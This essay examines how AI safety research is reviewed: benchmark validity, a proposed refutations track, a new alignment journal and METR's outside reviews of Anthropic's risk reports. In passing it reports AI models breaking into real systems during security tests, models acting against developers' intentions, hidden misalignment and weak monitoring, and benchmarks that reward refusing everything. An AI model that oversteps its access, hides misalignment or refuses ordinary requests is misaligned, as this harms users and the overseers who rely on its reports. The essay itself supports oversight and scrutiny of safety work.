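A safety paper can be well written and have honest references, yet its result may not mean what it seems to mean. For a benchmark, the main concern is construct validity, which is how well a score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities they could not observe directly, such as personality.

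Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. The benchmark is supposed to measure multi-step reasoning, and a model gets a point if its final answer to a word problem exactly matches the correct one. But a model could reason soundly and still fail because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. It could also succeed because the question, or a very similar one, was in its training data. When researchers wrote new, similar problems, models did significantly worse on them, so some of the earlier success probably came from memorization. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics but should be treated with caution as a test of logical reasoning.

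They asked 29 experts to examine all 445 benchmarks in this way. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Used a definition that is widely agreed | 41% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims | 53% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar things | 35% |
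| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently examined 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues do not report these results separately for the alignment benchmarks, but they note that such benchmarks often measure something whose definition is disputed, such as "harmlessness". The definition can determine which model looks safest. If a test only counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about the safe dose of a drug, gets a perfect score. The same model may rank last if the test also deducts points for refusing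 reasonable questions.

The lack of statistics matters most when failures are rare. If a model gives no harmful answers in a test of 100 questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Over a million similar requests, that would be 30,000 harmful answers. A regulator could easily read too much into a correctly calculated "0%" that is reported without a margin of error.

Average scores can also hide a danger. Bean and colleagues praise an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues that ran the same tasks many times. The model's highest-scoring answers were rare, which showed that it could do the tasks even though it would usually fail them. This matters for dangerous abilities because someone who wants to misuse a model can try again.

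### When a safety score tracks general ability

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks. The checks are whether a benchmark's scores agree with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether they do not merely follow tests of something else (discriminant validity).

Discriminant validity, or whether a test measures something distinct from related traits, is a particular problem for safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) drew attention to safety benchmarks whose scores rise with a model's general ability. If a safety score and a measure of general ability have a correlation of 0.9 across models, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety score, leaving 19% for everything else, including random error and any real work on safety. A company could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary improvement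 in its models as progress on safety.

A high correlation does not always make a benchmark bad, because a more capable model may be safer in some respects. For example, it may understand an instruction better or know that two medicines are dangerous together. Such a benchmark can help users choose a model, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a new safety method works. To test the method, researchers would need to compare models of similar ability, or the same model with and without the method.

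Publication pressure gives researchers little reason to check whether a benchmark's scores follow general ability. A paper that introduces a new benchmark and reports scores for a dozen models looks complete without this check, which takes more work and might show that the benchmark adds nothing new.

### Whether volume caused these faults

Flawed papers were getting through review before the present surge in submissions, so reviewers' workload may not fully explain why weak benchmarks are accepted. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects disputed papers going back to 2014, when NeurIPS received only 1,678 submissions. Its oldest example is Doc2Vec, a method with nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced.

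Several of the disputed papers had also received more attention than most. Critics showed that a privacy method from an ICML 2022 award winner gave no better privacy than a simple alternative. A year later, a critic argued that the main contribution of another award winner had been known for eight years. Two more appeared in *Nature*, which has its own editors and reviewers, so crowding at the conferences cannot explain why they were accepted.

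Schaeffer and colleagues chose their examples to support a proposal, and some of the critiques they cite are their own. They admit that each anecdote probably has two sides. The cases show that serious errors can pass review without a surge in submissions, but not how often this happened in any year.

The benchmark review cannot fill this gap. Only 14 of the 2,189 papers that Bean and colleagues first selected by keyword came from 2018 and 2019, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. Their data also stop in 2024, before the steepest growth. A fairer test would be to have experts apply the same questions to a mixture of benchmarks from 2021 and 2026 with the dates removed.

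Higher submission volume makes errors harder to correct, even if it does not make each paper worse. At the rate suggested by the 2021 two-committee experiment, about 79 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 have a fatal flaw that a second committee would have caught. As the number of papers grows, more people must be willing to look for such flaws after publication, but they currently get little reward for doing so.

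### A track for refutations and critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each to create a track for papers that challenge earlier research. The large conferences generally have no equivalent of a journal's editors, who can attach a correction to a paper or force its retraction. Critics instead write blog posts and comments, which nobody reviews and many readers never see. One researcher found that a paper had compared its new training method with a poorly tuned version of the standard one. He described the problem on social media but did not write a paper about it, because he thought the field would not value one.

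The proposed track would work as follows:

1. Researchers submit a critique of someone else's paper or their own. It may report a failed replication, but it can also accept the results and argue that the conclusions do not follow.
2. Reviewers judge whether the critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential the original paper is.
3. The original authors can respond during the review.
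4. If the conference accepts the critique, it links it to the original paper, so that people who find one will also find the other.

The link could be especially useful to outsiders, such as a government official who looks up a safety benchmark but is unlikely to follow arguments about it on social media. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that errors can "propagate false impressions of AI safety".

Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss three objections, one of which is that conferences already publish good critiques. NeurIPS gave an award in 2021 to a paper questioning years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In machine learning security, researchers have repeatedly published re-tests that broke earlier defences. Bean and colleagues' review appeared in the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such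 papers have a harder time in review, because many reviewers do not care about the work being criticised and a few are connected with it. This is plausible, but their evidence is anecdotal. Comparing the scores of critiques with those of other papers at ICLR, where all reviews are public, would provide better evidence.

A second objection is that the track would encourage quibbling and personal attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject minor complaints and require authors to criticise the research, not the researchers. Another risk is that a language model can list dozens of faults in any paper, and people under pressure to publish would have a reason to submit these lists as critiques. The submission limits that conferences already have could help, as could requiring critics to show that a fault changes a main result.

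The third objection is that a refutation may be wrong. One group of critics has already had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments. Letting the original authors respond should catch some mistakes, but it also lets them wear down a reviewer who would rather not argue.

The extra work for reviewers would be modest. If the track received 500 papers and each had three two-hour reviews, reviewing them would take 3,000 hours, less than 2% of the time NeurIPS reviewing takes now. Some of those papers would have gone to the main track anyway.

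A more basic limitation is that critics can refute only definite claims. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that the inventors of one privacy method called it private without defining what that meant. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined came with no definition of what they measured. Critics also cannot refute an interpretability abstract that specialists cannot understand after three readings. Reviewers have to deal with such papers before acceptance, by asking the authors what result would prove them wrong.

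Program chairs have the authority to create a refutations track. NeurIPS did something similar in 2021, when it created a track for datasets and benchmarks, partly because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work. Benchmarks for language models have since multiplied, though the popularity of chatbots would have produced many of them anyway, and Bean and colleagues' results suggest that the track did not ensure their quality. A refutations track might likewise produce many critiques of uneven quality.

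The replication track's main attraction for safety research is that a student who spent a year checking a test for a dangerous ability could publish the work as a conference paper. As proposed, though, the track would mostly reward that student for finding a fault in a famous paper. A student who confirmed that a little-known test works would get little credit, even if a company relied on that test to decide whether to release a model. The organisers could avoid this by judging replication plans before anyone knows the results, as some journals do, and by considering who depends on the original finding as well as how many people have cited it.

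## Reviewing safety research outside the conferences: a new journal and an outside review of a company's risk report

Much safety research never reaches a conference. AI companies publish assessments of their own models on their websites, and independent researchers post arguments and experiments on sites such as the Alignment Forum. Readers get this work immediately, and it doesn't add to the conferences' workload. But its authors choose who checks it before publication, and often nobody does.

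In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published the report on its own blog with two reviews, one by its staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Few online posts are reviewed this closely. The founders of the new Alignment journal write that online work often lacks deep expert review unless it is extremely popular.

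The journal would bring more of this work into formal peer review. METR examines a company's claims about its own models, partly using documents the public can't see.

### Why alignment researchers want a journal

The journal's founders criticize every existing venue. They say traditional journals are slow and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences, in their view, favour short-term capability gains over conceptual understanding, and the reviewers are rushed and have little reason to try hard. They also say workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. The complaint about filtering is only partly fair, since reviewers at the interpretability workshop seemed able to pick out the best papers.

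Alignment researchers had debated a similar proposal online in 2021. Its author argued that some of the field's best-known theoretical work was hard to get accepted at a conference, and that public comments on it were rarely as thorough as a proper review. The most careful criticism circulated in private documents, which helped the people who wrote the work but left other readers unable to tell whether anyone competent had checked it.

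Others doubted that peer review would give authors better feedback. One physicist recalled that the only useful comment on several published papers was about a typo in an equation. Another researcher saw peer review mainly as quality control and thought the most valuable feedback, a suggestion to combine one idea with another, was more likely to come up in conversation. Critics also warned that a new journal would have little prestige and might isolate safety researchers from the rest of machine learning.

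One person's experience in physics is weak evidence, and the objection applies mainly to what authors gain. A regulator benefits from quality control even if the author learns nothing from it. Reviewers also sometimes find serious errors. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee caught fatal flaws that the other had missed.

The person who proposed a journal in 2021 did not expect it to create publication pressure, because alignment researchers' employers were not pushing them to publish. The new journal's founders, however, criticise workshops for offering nothing formal for "career progression". If the journal does help careers, people will submit to it for that reason, and it could face a smaller version of the conferences' problem, though an editor handling a few dozen papers can reject weak ones more easily than a program chair handling thirty thousand.

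### Paying reviewers and publishing their opinions

The Alignment journal plans to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 per review. The founders offer one possible scale:

- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper, leaving out appendices
- twice that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for every week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", which appears with the published paper

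A reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for a standard review delivered in three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent one delivered in two weeks if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The bonus for excellence here is $500, as much as the reviewer would earn by finishing five weeks sooner. A reviewer who needs another week to make a review excellent would therefore earn more by taking it.

The pay scale would give editors a lot of power, because they would decide which reviews are excellent. The founders acknowledge that editors might favour their friends, and that reviewers might suspect their pay depends on whether they liked the paper. Payment could also weaken the motivation of people who now review out of duty. Some experts, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas, could not accept the money, so the journal would let reviewers direct it to a charity.

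The founders think spending an average of about $3,000 to review each paper is reasonable. By their estimate, a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost. A journal that reviewed 100 papers a year would need $300,000 a year, which a few donors could provide. At the same rate, reviewing all 30,709 papers at NeurIPS 2026 would cost $92 million.

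Reviewer abstracts could be especially useful to outsiders. In one to three paragraphs, a reviewer would describe a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and suggest who should read it. An official deciding how far to trust a safety test could learn more from this than from knowing that the paper was accepted, and would not have to read a long exchange between authors and reviewers.

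But only accepted papers would get one. Authors who could not agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors could withdraw the paper, and nothing would appear. A reviewer who wants the paper published therefore has some reason to soften the criticism. If the journal rejects a paper, the discussion stays private unless the authors release it, although reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere. ICLR makes its reviews public, so outsiders get more help judging rejected work there.

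The anonymity rules may also affect decisions. Reviewers would know who wrote the paper but would stay anonymous to the authors during review. If the paper was accepted, the journal would normally publish the reviewers' names, while reviewers who rejected a paper would remain anonymous. Public credit and the $300 bonus therefore depend on acceptance, which gives reviewers a small incentive to be generous. But a named reviewer's reputation could suffer if the paper turns out to be wrong.

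The founders tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. They were very pleased with the abstracts, and authors and reviewers argued over them less than expected. The first reports arrived promptly, possibly because of the conference deadline, but reviewers were slow to reply afterwards. The founders described these results before they had paid anyone or asked the reviewers' opinion. The trial shows that people will write reviewer abstracts, but it is weak evidence that paying reviewers improves reviews.

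The journal had not opened when its founders described their plans in early 2026. They expected to take the first submissions in April at the earliest, and even if they did, the journal has had only about eight months to review papers. They planned to publish papers one at a time instead of in issues. They did not plan to accept replications at first, so people who repeat someone else's safety test would still need another venue.

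### What the journal would leave to AI

The journal would let authors and reviewers use language models freely, as long as they took responsibility for the result. Its own tools would mostly do things that authors and reviewers cannot easily do for themselves. In a second set of plans, the Alignment journal describes three:

1. Before review, software would look for mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm. If it proved accurate, it might later return flawed papers to their authors automatically, and the authors could resubmit after considering the criticism.
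2. A language model would suggest reviewers, including people in other fields whom the editor has never heard of. In a survey of editors, 75% named finding willing reviewers as the hardest part of their job. Bad suggestions do little harm because the editor can ignore them.
3. A specialised service would write a report on the paper for about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own, so that it could not influence their first impression.

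A trial at AAAI's 2026 meeting gives some idea of how useful the reports would be. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, to each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest differences was in finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed something humans would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their own evaluation.

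The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. This matters more in alignment than in many other subjects, because alignment researchers have few settled methods and often disagree about which questions are worth asking. An AI report could still free an expert from checking algebra. Another journal, *Mirror*, is fully automated and publishes interpretability research that language models conduct and write.

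The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research, mainly in economics and policy, without accepting or rejecting anything, and the papers stay wherever their authors put them. It has compared its evaluators' ratings with those of language models. The best models agreed with the human evaluators about as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. But the comparison covered only 33 to 45 papers, depending on the model. With 40 papers, a measured correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

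Public evaluation would suit company reports well, because a company that publishes on its own website doesn't need a journal's acceptance. METR already reviews some of these reports in a similar way.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of the models it had used or released since February. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

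Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk as "low" for three main reasons. First, the models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm without anyone noticing. Second, they are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and their known misalignment should do little damage. Third, safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic included Claude's review of this assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

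METR agreed with the report's conclusion but gave less weight to most of its argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers rely much less on the safeguards or on training meant to align the models. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

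How long the low estimate will hold depends on the reason for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe unnoticed, a 20% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The total risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe unnoticed and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 10%. A company that relies on its models' limitations therefore needs a new argument as soon as the models improve.

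The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. However, some unpublished examples in the internal report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

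METR had criticised an earlier report in much the same way. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the argument relied on a survey about how people used the models, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not do such research in important fields.

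Conference reviewers rarely bring their own evidence, but METR (2026) did in another review that year, using its measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete. An outside organisation that regularly tests models can therefore check a company's conclusion even when the company has argued for it badly.

### More access, less published evidence

On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access to the company's information much like an employee's. The company cannot veto what the team's six members publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to leave out certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

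METR published its first findings from a high-access assessment on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Its view of the risk | Its main criticism |
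|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The report and some unpublished material | Very low, as Anthropic said | The evidence did not support the conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Low, as Anthropic said | The methods might have missed a higher risk |
| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Low, as Anthropic said | The models may have crossed the warning threshold |

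Readers could see less of the evidence behind the November findings. METR explains in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what had been removed.

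Anthropic's reason for withholding the information may be sound, since faster progress at its competitors could make AI more dangerous. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial value decided a particular case. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders can't check whether they would interpret it differently.

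Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned about this kind of problem before the new terms, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and the science is too young. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and scientists can judge the investigators. Cotra admits that METR does not fully meet this standard itself. In August it published the methods it used to investigate an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not the prompts or code. Most authors at NeurIPS 2019 released their code, but few of them had to protect a company's secrets.

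Asking for evidence can be useful even if the public never sees it and the reviewer never writes about it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 records for such cases but had missed one set. Its staff noticed the gap in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

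### Who decides what an outside reviewer sees

Critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be an effective check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

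METR publicly called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is some evidence against the charge that friendship has silenced it. But METR agreed that the risk was low or very low in all three of the 2026 reviews above, so they can't show what either side would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. The point about authority also still holds under the new terms, because Anthropic offered the access voluntarily.

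A dispute at OpenAI shows how much an outside reviewer depends on the company's staff. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

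The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate secrets and may reasonably fire employees who ignore the limits on sharing them. But by both accounts, OpenAI set those limits and judged whether its staff had broken them. Employees who are unsure where the limits lie may now tell METR less than they are allowed to, and a reviewer who relies on conversations with staff would struggle to notice what was missing.

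### Comparing the three kinds of review

| | Conference (NeurIPS) | Alignment journal, as planned | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The paper and any code or data the authors attach | The paper and a private discussion with the authors | Only an internal report for the October review; now much like an employee's |
| **Expertise** | Whoever the software can match from a very large pool | Specialists invited from any field | People who test advanced models for a living |
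| **Payment** | Usually none | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per review | METR pays its own staff; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace |
| **Independence** | Formal conflict rules, and authors do not choose reviewers | Authors may suggest reviewers, and editors usually invite at most one of them | Social ties, and access that the company can withdraw |
| **After a bad verdict** | The authors lose a publication but can resubmit | The same, and the criticism usually stays private | The company may face embarrassment but can carry on |

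Conferences have the clearest rules on independence, but their reviewers see the least evidence. If authors ran ten tests and reported only the best three, a NeurIPS reviewer would have no practical way to find out. An evaluator embedded in a company might find the other seven in its files. But six people can't examine everything, and access alone is not enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and tests that others can repeat.

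All three draw on a small community. The conflict rules that stop recent co-authors from reviewing one another would be hard to apply strictly at a journal devoted to alignment, and even harder at METR. The journal's editors hope to avoid this problem by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring fields. METR could similarly invite one or two outside scientists into each assessment, on the same confidentiality terms, and let them publish a separate opinion.

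The three also differ in the consequences of a bad verdict. A student whose paper a conference rejects may miss out on a doctoral place, so reviewers have power over people whose work is mostly harmless. METR has no comparable power over Anthropic, whose models could do far more damage, and the company could keep using the same models after reading the words "far from adequate".

### What the law adds

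Some American states have begun to make part of this compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered, so bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

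Published frameworks give outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct, but they don't give outsiders access to the company. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Companies subject to the law will then no longer be able to skip a year's outside review.

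This answers one of SE Gyges's objections, but whether it answers others will depend on the details. If a company can choose and pay its auditor, it may prefer an undemanding one. Auditors also need a standard to check against. They can easily tell whether a company ran the tests its framework promised, but will find it much harder to tell whether those tests would reveal a misaligned model because, as Cotra points out, scientists have no settled way to measure that. An audit could easily confirm that a company had followed its plan and miss that the plan was inadequate.

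California's law also protects whistleblowers. Such protections usually cover employees who report a danger to the authorities or to someone senior in the company. They may do little for a researcher who tells a private evaluator more than the employer permits. OpenAI's critics and defenders are arguing about roughly this situation. Lawmakers could fix this by giving auditors a right to question staff and protecting staff who answer.

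### A paper and a decision

Company risk reports and research papers have different purposes, which limits the comparison. A paper is supposed to add to knowledge, and if the evidence is weak, reviewers can reject it and wait for something better. A risk report supports a decision that the company will make anyway, such as whether to keep using a model. If the company waits for better evidence before deciding, the model usually stays in use in the meantime.

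This is why METR could sensibly endorse a conclusion in May while finding the argument for it inadequate. A journal would not publish a badly argued paper just because a reviewer knew from other sources that its conclusion was true. Risk reports also go out of date faster than journal papers. METR's October verdict applied to the models Anthropic had in July and would not apply to a much more capable successor.

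The methods in a risk report can stay useful longer than its conclusions about a particular model. If Anthropic submitted its method of testing for hidden misalignment to a journal, specialists could spend months looking for cases where it fails, without having to decide whether any particular model was safe. METR would then know how much to trust the method when the next report relied on it.
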